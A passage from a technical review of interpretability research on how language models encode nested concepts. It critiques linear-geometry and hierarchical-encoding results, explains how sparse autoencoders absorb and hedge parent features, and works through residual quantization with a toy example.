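The derivation explains the right angles that Park and colleagues found using complete word lists, and the number of dimensions explains the simplices. Neither result is evidence that training organised the vectors by category. Park and colleagues acknowledge that set inclusion alone can give right angles, so they reran the test with a separate 70% sample of words for each concept.

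With separate samples, about 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample. If the vectors are random, those words score 0 on the parent's vector, so the child's average score falls from 1 to 0.7 and the angle is no longer a right angle. For a parent with two or three times as many words as the child, and plain averages as concept vectors, the cosine should be between −0.24 and −0.19. Park and colleagues report cosines of about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and near 0 for the real ones.

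The right angle could survive only if the held-out words also scored about 1 on average. It is therefore much the same finding as the scores on those words, and the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. Any leak between forms of the same word would affect both results.

The derivation does not explain the held-out scores. If all token vectors are perpendicular, a word left out of the average scores 0, no matter how sensible the category is. The derivation also does not explain the similarity between siblings, since averages of separate sets of perpendicular vectors are themselves perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues did not score held-out words, but their nonsense categories would make a good test. If these categories scored near 1 on words that were not used to build the vectors, the best evidence for a hierarchical geometry would no longer support it.

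The objection also weakens a result that seems to be about the model's behaviour. Park and colleagues took the difference between two concept vectors, such as animal minus plant, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the model's final activation. They then measured the change in the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, averaged over all pairs with one token from each of two concepts. The theory predicts that adding animal minus plant causes a large change between plants and animals and none between mammals and reptiles.

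| Difference added | Change for that pair of concepts | Pair of child concepts | Change for the child pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages match the prediction well, but individual pairs do not. A spread of 1.22 means that adding "animal" typically changes the odds between one mammal and one reptile by a factor of up to about three, in either direction.

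This experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the same geometry again. The change equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two token vectors, whatever text the model has read. Park and colleagues also measured the change on the same words they had used to build the vectors, so random vectors would give a similar table. For two groups of 300 random vectors each, the change for the parents would average about 3.7, with a spread of about 1.4, and the change for the children would average 0. For two groups of 50, the smallest size allowed, the parents' change would be about 9. Only the scientist and contestant result is clearly larger than arbitrary groups could produce. Repeating the experiment with held-out words would show how much of the other changes comes from meaning.

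### Multi-word names and middle layers

Many concepts have names longer than one token, and a model may compute a word's category long before its last layer. Sakata and colleagues designed linear hierarchical encoding to handle both cases. They built trees for locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms, in which every entry has one parent. The location tree is by far the largest, with 27,971 places at its lowest level. For each model, they kept only the relations it identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the scores cover only hierarchies the model had already learned.

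The method starts from a prompt such as "Osaka is part of". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in one layer, and let o be the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in another layer. The method approximates the model's computation from s to o by a linear map:

R(s) = Ws + b

Sakata and colleagues compute W from the model itself by averaging the Jacobian over many examples. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Each step in the tree, such as the one from city to country, has its own W.

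They then run the map backwards, to find the activation that a child of Japan should have:

v = average of W†(o − b), rescaled to length 1

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only W's strongest directions. A child's predicted parent is the one whose v has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

To test the maps on unfamiliar branches, Sakata and colleagues divided each tree just below its root. In the location tree, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They compared the method with two alternatives: averaging the activations of a parent's children, and a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that they helped by letting it train on some of the test data. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

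| Domain | Averaging, accuracy | Support vector machine, accuracy | Linear hierarchical encoding, accuracy | Linear hierarchical encoding, causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Causality is the share of edits that made the new parent more probable than the old one. The best alternative scored 0.58 on this measure for locations and between 0.20 and 0.35 elsewhere. The accuracy on new branches is good evidence that the map from child to parent generalises, because memorising which European cities belong to which countries would not help with Asian ones.

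The accuracy scores are hard to interpret because they average over levels of very different difficulty. The location tree has 5 entries at its top level and 263 two levels below, so a correct guess is far more likely near the top. The causality scores also depend on which examples the filter keeps. For research topics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.35 on its own test set but 0.12 on the examples that all four models in the study had answered correctly.

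The method also handles each level separately, so its answers for different levels can contradict each other. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia, which does not include India. It classified the dolphin correctly as a cetacean and then as a fish. A model that represented the tree as a whole would presumably make fewer such errors, but the errors may come from the maps rather than the model.

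### Transfer between domains

If a model represented "is a kind of" or "is part of" in a general way, a map learned in one domain might work in another. Sakata and colleagues trained maps on each domain and tested them on the others. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked. So a direction learned from locations can help to read off a person's occupation but is not much use for changing it.

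They favour the explanation that each domain uses its own part of the activation space. Accuracy and causality were highest when the inverse map kept roughly 150 to 250 directions, out of 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. The directions that the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within one. This would explain why edits fail to transfer. It also suggests that a method that looks for a single "parent" direction shared by animals, cities and companies would miss most of what affects the output.

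Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the domains have similar shapes. They compared the clouds of concept vectors using persistent homology, which tracks the clusters and holes that appear as one connects points further and further apart. By this measure, the average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns sampled from other text, such as film reviews.

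The comparison is not a fair test of hierarchy, though, because the two sets of vectors were processed differently. The vectors for the hierarchical domains had gone through the inverse maps, averaging, and rescaling to length 1, while the activations for the sampled nouns came straight from the model. The shared processing could make the hierarchical domains resemble each other. A better baseline would assign the same children to random parents and apply all the same steps. If the clouds from random trees were as close to each other as those from real trees, the method would be enough to explain the similar shapes.

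### When the categories come from outside

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, and Sakata and colleagues took theirs from ready-made trees. Given labels, a geometric measurement can refute a claim about nesting, as it would have if held-out animal words had scored 0. It can also show that a simple linear operation recovers a category. But the measurements give no reason to think that "animal" would stand out, among the very many directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, to someone who wasn't looking for it. The same words could be sorted by size, danger or whether the things live in water, and a vector for each of these properties might pass the held-out test too.

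Whether a method without labels finds a concept depends partly on how much of each activation the concept accounts for, which a score of 1 doesn't measure. A concept vector of length 1 can give a score of 1 to a token vector with a squared length of 2,048, even though the concept makes up only about 0.05% of that squared length. In practice, estimates of the concept vector are noisy, so a high held-out score requires a larger component. If the concept vector is a simple average of 35 words, a score of 0.9 requires a shared component with about a quarter of the squared length of an average token vector. For a broad concept with 700 words, averaging removes much more of the noise, so about 1% is enough.

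A good score therefore guarantees least about the size of the broadest concepts. Whitening makes size harder to judge because it rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance. An ordinary autoencoder is trained on activations at their original scale, where "animal" could be one of the largest components or one of the smallest.

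## What a sparsity penalty does to nested concepts

A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so it learns separate latents for "animal" and "dog" only if its training objective favours them. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few or weak activations, regardless of how the latents are related in meaning. When concepts are nested, both rewards can lead the autoencoder to learn latents that don't match the categories a person would choose.

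### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, many more fired on base64, and the researchers called this pattern feature splitting.

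One simple way to look for a hierarchy is to train dictionaries of increasing size and link each broad latent to the narrower ones it splits into. Bricken and colleagues drew such a graph for latents that fire in technical writing. Latents merged as well as split from one size to the next, so the graph was not a tree.

It is also unclear whether the broad latents correspond to anything in the model. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has a large set of very specific features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. If so, a broad latent may exist only because the dictionary is too small to give each feature its own latent. Splitting would then be evidence that similar features lie close together, but not that the model has a separate feature for the parent concept.

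### Feature families

A hierarchy might also appear within a single dictionary, as a common latent that fires alongside several rarer ones. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) call such a group a feature family in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained top-k autoencoders on text embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, with each whole abstract represented by one vector.

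Their method counts how often each pair of latents fires on the same abstract and divides the count by how often one of the two fires. It discards values below 0.1, keeps the strongest links that form a tree (a maximum spanning tree), and points each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. It then removes the parents and repeats the procedure to find smaller families. The typical family had five to seven latents, and between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe well enough to predict where it fired.

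In the astrophysics dictionary with 6,144 latents, parents fired with their children about 12 times as often as the children fired with each other. In the machine learning dictionary of the same size, the ratio was 3.5, and in the largest machine learning dictionary it was 1.2.

These ratios are weaker evidence of nesting than they seem. A spanning tree algorithm produces a tree from any data, and the direction of each link depends only on how often the latents fire. If latents fired independently, a parent ten times as common as its children would still fire with each child ten times as often as two children fired together. The threshold of 0.1 is also far below the overlap of nearly 1 needed to say that a child implies its parent. Rerunning the method after shuffling each latent's activations, which keeps its frequency the same, would show how many families arise by chance.

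The families did have some practical use. O'Neill and colleagues changed the strength of a whole family in the embedding of a search query and asked a language model which topic had changed in the results. Weakening a family worked better than rewriting the query in words, but strengthening it did not.

### Absorption in the toy model

The sparsity penalty discourages parent and child latents from firing together, which is a further problem for any method that relies on them doing so. In the toy model of four concepts, suppose a dictionary has to encode an unspecified animal at (4, 0, 0) and a dog at (4, 1, 0). A person would probably want one latent along (1, 0, 0) for "animal" and another along (0, 1, 0) for dog's offset. As before, a dog would activate the first at 4 and the second at 1.

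But the second latent could instead point at dog, in the direction (4, 1, 0)/√17. It then reconstructs a dog by itself, with an activation of √17 (about 4.12). Both solutions reconstruct the input exactly, but the second reduces the total activation from 5 to 4.12 and the number of active latents from two to one. It therefore incurs a smaller penalty whether the penalty depends on total activation or on the number of active latents.

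It only works if the animal latent stops firing on dogs. An encoder can arrange this by subtracting dog's offset. With weights (1, −4, 0), the animal latent fires at 4 on the unspecified animal and at 4 − 4 = 0 on a dog. It fires at 8 on a cat, because the toy model puts cat opposite dog on the same axis. If cat's offset had its own axis, the latent would still fire at 4 on cats. The latent's decoder direction is still (1, 0, 0), so someone who inspected that direction, or the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, would reasonably label the latent "animal" and not notice that it doesn't fire on dogs.

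Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The share of dog inputs that activate the animal latent falls from 1 to 0. Some evidence of the hierarchy remains in the decoder, where the dog latent now contains the animal direction. The cosine between the two is 0.97 in the toy model. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between encoder and decoder might be used to recover the hierarchy.

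### Why the penalty favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version for a parent feature f₁ and a child feature f₂, which are perpendicular and have length 1. The child never appears without the parent. Let p₁₀ be the probability that only the parent is present and p₁₁ the probability that both are. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The parent latent's encoder direction is f₁ − δf₂, and its decoder direction is f₁.
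- The child latent's encoder direction is f₂, and its decoder direction is f₂ + δf₁.

With δ = 0 each latent matches its own feature, and with δ = 1 absorption is complete. The possible inputs give:

| Input | Probability | Parent latent | Child latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | p₁₀ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | p₁₁ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ |
| Neither | the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

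The reconstruction is perfect for every δ because the child never appears without its parent. If it did, the decoder would add an unwanted δf₁, giving a squared error of δ². The average total activation is p₁₀ + (2 − δ)p₁₁, which falls as δ rises, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption.

The proof lets the child latent's decoder vector grow to length √2, which makes its activation smaller than it would be in a dictionary where every direction has length 1, like that of Bricken and colleagues. If we fix the length at 1, the child latent's activation becomes √(1 + δ²), and the total on inputs with both features is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This total still falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds, but with a smaller reduction. The proof compares only the solutions described by δ, so it can't show that training will reach the one with full absorption.

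Simulations suggest that a sparsity penalty often makes an autoencoder absorb a parent concept into its child's latent. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still recovered the two unrelated features. Absorption was milder when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, with the parent latent firing at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

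Replacing the L1 penalty with a top-k rule doesn't prevent absorption. Absorption frees a latent that the autoencoder can use for another feature, which improves the reconstruction for a given k. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated BatchTopK autoencoder.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in trained language models because it provides nested features with known answers. The word "short" always begins with S, so "starts with S" is a parent of "short". They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They fitted a linear probe for each letter to the activations at that last word.

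They tested Gemma-2-2B with the residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, in widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in the sparsest SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with many active latents missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

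One of these latents, in layer 3, looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of a detector's positives that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect). But it doesn't fire on "short". A second latent fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation on "short" is about five times the first latent's typical activation. It therefore adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

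Chanin and colleagues checked that this component affects the model's answer. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for S far more than setting any other latent to zero. After they removed the probe direction from the "short" latent, setting that latent to zero had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carries the spelling information that the latent for S should have carried.

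Not every missing word is a case of absorption. In one dictionary, the latent for L had split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, which together do the job well. The metric therefore has to allow for splitting:

1. Find the set of latents that together represent the letter. Start with the best one and add another as long as it raises the F1 score of a probe trained on the set by more than 0.03.
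2. Find words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which every latent in the set is silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much removing each active latent would reduce the score of the correct letter relative to the average score of the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

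The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the full probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and top-k SAEs on the smaller models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. Both trends fit the theory, since a wider dictionary has more room for narrow latents such as "short", and a stricter limit on activity increases the benefit of having one fewer active latent.

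The metric probably underestimates the problem because it doesn't count words on which the main latent still fires weakly, or words for which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, and editing the original word has little effect.

The evidence is weaker for concepts like "animal". In the spelling task, the children are individual words, and the dictionary would very likely have latents for common words anyway. The proof applies equally to dogs and animals if their features are arranged in the way it requires. Measuring the rate for such concepts would require reliable labels for when an animal is present in a text, and these are harder to get than first letters.

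### When several children are present

The toy model has one child per input, but a sentence may mention apples, bananas and pears together. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask when encoding such an input by its parent alone gives a lower loss. They represent the parent by a direction v and each child by v + αrᵢ, where α is the size of the child's offset, and v and the rᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. An input with k children is the sum of their vectors, which is kv plus the k offsets.

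Their cost is the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed price λ for every active latent, however strongly it fires. The two options are:

- **Child coding** uses one latent for each child present. The reconstruction is exact, so the cost is λk.
- **Parent coding** uses a single latent for v, with activation k. It loses all k offsets, each with squared length α², so the cost is λ + α²k.

The costs are equal when λ(k − 1) = α²k, which gives the boundary

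λ = α²k/(k − 1)

When λ is above this boundary, parent coding gives a lower loss than child coding. With α = 0.5 and k = 3, the boundary is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375, where both options have a loss of 1.125. For the same α, the boundary is 0.5 with two children present and approaches 0.25 as the number of children grows. With one child present there is no boundary, because the loss is λ for child coding and λ + α² for parent coding.

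Zhang, Yuan and colleagues call the switch to parent coding "absorption", which is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by the term. In *A is for Absorption*, the child's latent comes to include the parent's direction and the parent's latent stops firing, whereas in *HiPACE*, the parent's latent remains and the children's disappear. Chanin and colleagues would use "full absorption" for child coding, in which the latents already contain v. The arrangement a person would want, with one latent for the parent and one for each offset, incurs a penalty of λ(k + 1). That is always λ more than child coding, so it never minimizes this objective.

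The formula did well in synthetic tests. In 30 combinations of family size and offset size, the sparsity penalty at which parent coding gave a lower loss for half of the inputs was within 5.3% of the prediction. This mostly confirms the algebra, because the test computed the loss of the same two options for each random input and didn't train anything. The trained top-k autoencoders are a better test, and the switch to parent coding came within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of 16 combinations. The four failures all had families of 16 children, where the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for offsets.

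The first test on a real model failed. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues took 50 WordNet families and a public SAE for Pythia-160m, a small open model. They estimated a boundary for each family and measured how often its members shared the same most active latent. A family with a higher boundary should collapse less easily, so they predicted a negative correlation and decided in advance that −0.6 or lower would count as a success. The result was +0.41. They traced the positive value to family size, since a single latent is more likely to be the most active one for a large share of a small family by chance. The test also went beyond what the theory covers, because each prompt contained only one family member and the theory has no boundary for one child. They had used family size in place of the number of children present.

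They then developed a different measure that compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent with how well they match the children. They settled on its definition before applying it to new families. After controlling for family size, they found that it correlated with the estimated boundary at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. The result did not hold for families with randomly substituted siblings, so it seems to depend on real families.

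However, this correlation supports the predicted order of the families rather than the boundary itself. Once we control for family size, the estimated boundary varies mainly with the size of the offsets. The correlation then means that an SAE represents children better, relative to their parent, when the children differ more from one another, which we would expect even without the formula. The SAEs had a fixed limit on active latents instead of a penalty λ, and the experiment did not vary that limit to test whether families collapse at the predicted point. Adding parent directions to the model's activations changed its output by the same amount as adding child directions, so that experiment doesn't distinguish parent directions from child directions either.

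### Feature hedging

Absorption can happen only when the dictionary has room for both parent and child. When there is room for only one, the reconstruction error causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging, where the latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Suppose the parent f₁ is present in 25% of inputs and the child f₂ in a fifth of those, and a dictionary has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along f₁, it fails to reconstruct the child on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it points along f₁ + 0.24f₂, there is some error whether or not the child accompanies the parent, but the average falls to about 0.038, the minimum for any direction. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on features with these frequencies, its component along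 f₂ was about a quarter of its component along f₁, close to the calculated 0.24.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixture, because the child appears only with the parent, so adding some of the child's direction never makes the latent fire on more inputs. Hedging also occurs without nesting. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other's direction, and a stronger penalty doesn't prevent this either. If they are positively correlated but not nested, a strong enough penalty can prevent hedging.

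Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared the old latents with those of a copy trained on the same text without the additions. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should have moved along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much greater in those with 4,096 or fewer, but it was above zero at every width.

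The random directions may be too easy a baseline. Trained latents point in directions where activations vary most, and accidental differences between two training runs probably lie in the same directions, so the score could be above zero without any hedging. Comparing the movement with directions from another trained SAE would be a stricter test. A weak baseline is less likely to explain the strong dependence on width, which the theory predicts.

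Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption makes them differ. *HiPACE* describes hedging as a mismatch between the two and dismisses it as an explanation for its results because the median cosine between them was 0.94. But hedged latents would also have a high cosine, so this check doesn't rule out hedging.

In a concept hierarchy, hedging may bias a broad latent towards its most common children. If a narrow dictionary is trained on text that mentions dogs more than other animals, its animal latent may contain some of dog's offset. Adding that latent to an activation would then favour dogs over cats, which Park and colleagues' ideal animal vector must not do. A wider dictionary can give dogs their own latent and remove the offset from the animal latent, but the sparsity penalty can then silence the animal latent on dogs. Changing the width therefore trades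 hedging against absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones to reduce absorption, face the same trade-off.

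## How residual quantization works, and what kind of tree it builds

When an input is about a dog, a sparse autoencoder can lower its sparsity penalty by activating only the "dog" latent instead of both "dog" and "animal". Residual quantization can't shorten its description this way, because it uses the same number of choices for every vector. Each choice approximates the remainder left by the earlier ones. The early choices usually remove most of the error and the later ones correct details, which resembles moving from "animal" to "dog". But the procedure only minimises the distance between each vector and its approximation, so its steps match the levels of a concept hierarchy only if distances between activations reflect that hierarchy.

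### The algorithm

Vector quantization, the single-step version, replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a finite learned list of vectors. The entry's position in the list is its code. Residual quantization uses L codebooks of K entries each. Write cₗ(k) for entry k of codebook l, and start with the whole vector as the remainder, r₀ = x. At each level l, the quantizer takes two steps:

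1. It finds the code kₗ of the nearest entry, which is the k that minimises ‖rₗ₋₁ − cₗ(k)‖².
2. It subtracts that entry to get the next remainder, rₗ = rₗ₋₁ − cₗ(kₗ).

The approximation is the sum of the chosen entries, c₁(k₁) + … + c_L(k_L), and the last remainder is its error.

With L levels of K entries each, the method stores L·K vectors but can describe up to K^L points, since any entry at one level can be combined with any entry at another. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs et al., 2021) gives the example of an audio compressor that uses 80 bits for each short frame of sound. A single codebook would need 2^80 entries, while eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each allow the same number of combinations with only 8,192 stored vectors.

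Choosing the nearest entry at each level doesn't always give the best sum. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the codebooks are {0, 10} and {−6, 1}, and x = 4. The nearest first entry is 0, and adding 1 leaves an error of 3, but choosing 10 and then −6 gives exactly 4. Some implementations therefore keep several candidates at each level. The first code may then not be the nearest entry, which makes it less safe to read as the vector's broad category.

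A codebook entry has a fixed length, unlike a latent in a sparse autoencoder, whose strength can vary. If "animal" appears at strengths of 2, 4 and 6, the quantizer needs three entries in the same direction, or has to correct the length at later levels. Matching pursuit, a related procedure, also subtracts a chosen vector and repeats on the remainder, but it first scales each vector to fit.

### Training the codebooks

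If the vectors are fixed, k-means clustering can learn the codebooks one level at a time. It assigns each vector to its nearest entry, moves each entry to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats. The remainders then become the data for the next level. *LESSRec* (2026) describes this procedure for codes that identify products in a recommendation system.

Many systems instead train the codebooks together with an autoencoder, which is called an RQ-VAE. An encoder maps the input x to a vector z, the quantizer approximates z with q, a sum of codebook entries, and a decoder reconstructs the input from q. Training requires gradients, which measure how a small change in z would affect the error. Choosing the nearest entry doesn't provide a useful gradient, because a small change in z usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally switches it to a different entry.

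*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), which deals with a single codebook, solves this by copying the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. The decoder receives

z + sg[q − z]

where sg means that training treats the bracket as a constant. The value of this expression is q, but its derivative with respect to z is 1, as if the quantizer weren't there. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the resulting gradients are biased but work well anyway.

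The copied gradient skips the codebook, so the entries need loss terms of their own. With rₗ₋₁ for the remainder entering level l, cₗ for the entry chosen there and x̂ for the decoder's output, the RQ-VAE loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + Σₗ ( ‖sg[rₗ₋₁] − cₗ‖² + β‖rₗ₋₁ − sg[cₗ]‖² )

The first term in the sum, the codebook loss, moves the chosen entry towards the remainder. The second, the commitment loss, is weighted by the constant β and moves the encoder's output so that the remainder stays close to the entry. If the remainder is 3 and the entry is 4, the codebook loss pulls the entry down and the commitment loss pushes the remainder up. The commitment loss matters for interpretation because it changes the vectors being described, so clusters in the encoder's output may be tighter than any in the original data.

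Moving averages can replace the codebook loss. Each entry keeps a running count N and a running sum m of the vectors assigned to it. When a batch assigns it n vectors with sum s, the update is

N ← 0.99N + 0.01n, m ← 0.99m + 0.01s, entry = m/N

Zeghidour and colleagues use this kind of update with the same decay factor of 0.99. They also pick a random number of levels for each training example and use only the levels up to that number, so the early codes have to give a usable approximation by themselves.

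### Unused entries

Training can leave most of a codebook unused, a problem called codebook collapse. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) gives the usual intuition: entries near the encoder's outputs receive more updates, which makes the other entries even less likely to be used. For example, suppose that level one of the toy model starts with entries at (0, 0, 0) and (0, 20, 0). Dog, cat, car and truck are all closer to the first entry. That entry is already at their average, and the second has no inputs to move it, so neither entry moves and all four inputs keep the same level-one code.

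Zeghidour and colleagues reduce the problem by running k-means on the first batch to place the entries near the data. When an entry's average number of assigned vectors falls below 2, they replace it with a random vector from the current batch. *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (2023) still found unused capacity in an audio model trained with both measures, and instead looks up codes in a space with few dimensions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, attribute collapse to each training step updating only the few selected entries. They pass all the entries through one shared linear layer, so that every update moves the whole codebook.

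*Finite Scalar Quantization* (2023) replaces the learned codebook with rounding. It limits each number in the encoder's output to a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few values. For example, three numbers with five allowed values each give 5³ = 125 codes. Because there are no codebook entries to train, none can be left without updates, and the method needs no codebook or commitment loss.

*Robust Residual Finite Scalar Quantization for Neural Compression* (2025) aims to repeat this rounding on the remainder. Each level needs a finer step than the last, because rounding 0.3 to a whole number gives 0 and leaves 0.3, which rounds to 0 again. The grid is also the same everywhere, so a code can match the average of the animals only if the encoder moves that average onto a grid point.

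### Four concepts and two levels

The toy model has dog at (4, 1, 0), cat at (4, −1, 0), car at (−4, 0, 1) and truck at (−4, 0, −1), and we assume they are equally common. With K = 2, the best entries for level one are (4, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0). These are the animal and vehicle vectors, and the quantizer finds them without labels. The mean squared error falls from 17 to 1.

The remainders are the four concepts' offsets, (0, ±1, 0) for dog and cat and (0, 0, ±1) for car and truck, which form a square. In standard residual quantization, one codebook at level two has to serve both animals and vehicles. If it has two entries, the quantizer can pair the offsets in three ways:

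- Dog with cat and car with truck puts both entries at (0, 0, 0), so the error stays at 1.
- Dog with car and cat with truck puts the entries at (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, −0.5, −0.5), with an error of 0.5.
- Dog with truck and cat with car also gives an error of 0.5.

Splitting them three to one gives about 0.67. The best codebook therefore has to group a kind of animal with a kind of vehicle. The data don't favour either grouping, so dog might share its second code with car in one training run and with truck in the next.

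All four concepts still get different pairs of codes, so the codes don't confuse dogs with cats. But if dog is grouped with car, the approximation of dog is (4, 0.5, 0.5), which contains half of dog's offset and half of car's. A better approximation requires more stored vectors:

| Codebook at level two | Vectors stored at both levels | Possible code pairs | Pairs in use | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
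| Two entries, shared | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Four entries, shared | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Two entries for each parent | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With four shared entries, each offset has its own code. The four unused pairs represent combinations such as an animal with a car's offset, (4, 0, 1). Leaving them unused is correct here, though designers of compact codes tend to see unused pairs as waste. *PRQ-KMeans* (2026) uses 1,024 entries at level one and 512 at level two on an industrial dataset. It changes the subtraction step so that the items occupy more of the 524,288 possible pairs. This helps to tell items apart, but using a higher share of pairs doesn't mean the hierarchy is better.

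### Sums instead of branches

A vector's codes up to a given level form a prefix, and prefixes always form a tree. Every vector with the prefix (1, 2) also has the prefix (1). Prefixes therefore always pass Grandien and colleagues' implication test, even if the vectors are random, so passing it isn't evidence of a hierarchy. The tree also gives each child exactly one parent, but a real concept may have several.

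The same second codebook is used under every first code, so the branches of this tree are not independent. Sharing a codebook suits attributes that cut across categories. If making a noun plural adds the same offset to the vectors for dog, cat, car and truck, then one entry can mean "plural" under every parent. Sharing suits nested concepts less well, because the difference between a dog and a cat has no counterpart among vehicles.

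*PaletteID* (2026) tested whether lower codes keep their meaning under different prefixes, using a model that predicts which items users will click on. The model learned a separate vector for each code under each prefix. After subtracting each prefix's average, the paper compared the vectors for the same code under two prefixes. The baseline compared vectors for unrelated codes under two prefixes. At level two, vectors for the same code were only slightly more alike than the baseline pairs, and at level three they were less alike. Part of this may be noise, because vectors for long prefixes receive fewer updates, but the result still suggests that people should label whole prefixes rather than individual codes.

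*Semantic Residual Vector Quantization for Sign Language Generation* (2026), which encodes signers' movements, shows a similar dependence on the first code. On one dataset, its nearest-neighbour score for matching signs of the same word was 0.69 with the first code alone and 0.74 after adding the later codes. Each later code scored far lower by itself. The first code therefore contains most of the information that identifies the word, while the later codes seem to describe details of the movement and need not correspond to narrower meanings.

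A learned encoder can also hide the poor fit between nested concepts and a shared codebook. In the toy model, it could add the second and third coordinates together, which gives dog (4, 1), cat (4, −1), car (−4, 1) and truck (−4, −1). Two levels of two entries each now describe all four vectors exactly, and a nonlinear decoder can restore the originals. But the error is zero only because the encoder has given dog and car the same offset. Someone who saw that dog and car share a second-level code might wrongly conclude that the original model represents them as related.

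### Large variance is not the same as general meaning

Level one separates animals from vehicles because that distinction accounts for most of the toy model's variance. Suppose each concept also appears in two contexts, which add a fourth coordinate of 6 or −6 unrelated to the concept's meaning. Separating animals from vehicles would now leave an error of 36 + 1 = 37, while separating the contexts would leave 16 + 1 = 17, so level one would separate the contexts and level two would separate animals from vehicles.

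The second code then means "animal" or "vehicle" in both contexts, so the quantizer still represents the distinction, but "animal" is no longer a single branch of the tree. It is split between the prefixes (1, 1) and (2, 1), and a person who examined only the first codes would not find it. If the contexts added 3 or −3 instead, separating animals from vehicles would leave an error of 10, and the original order would return.

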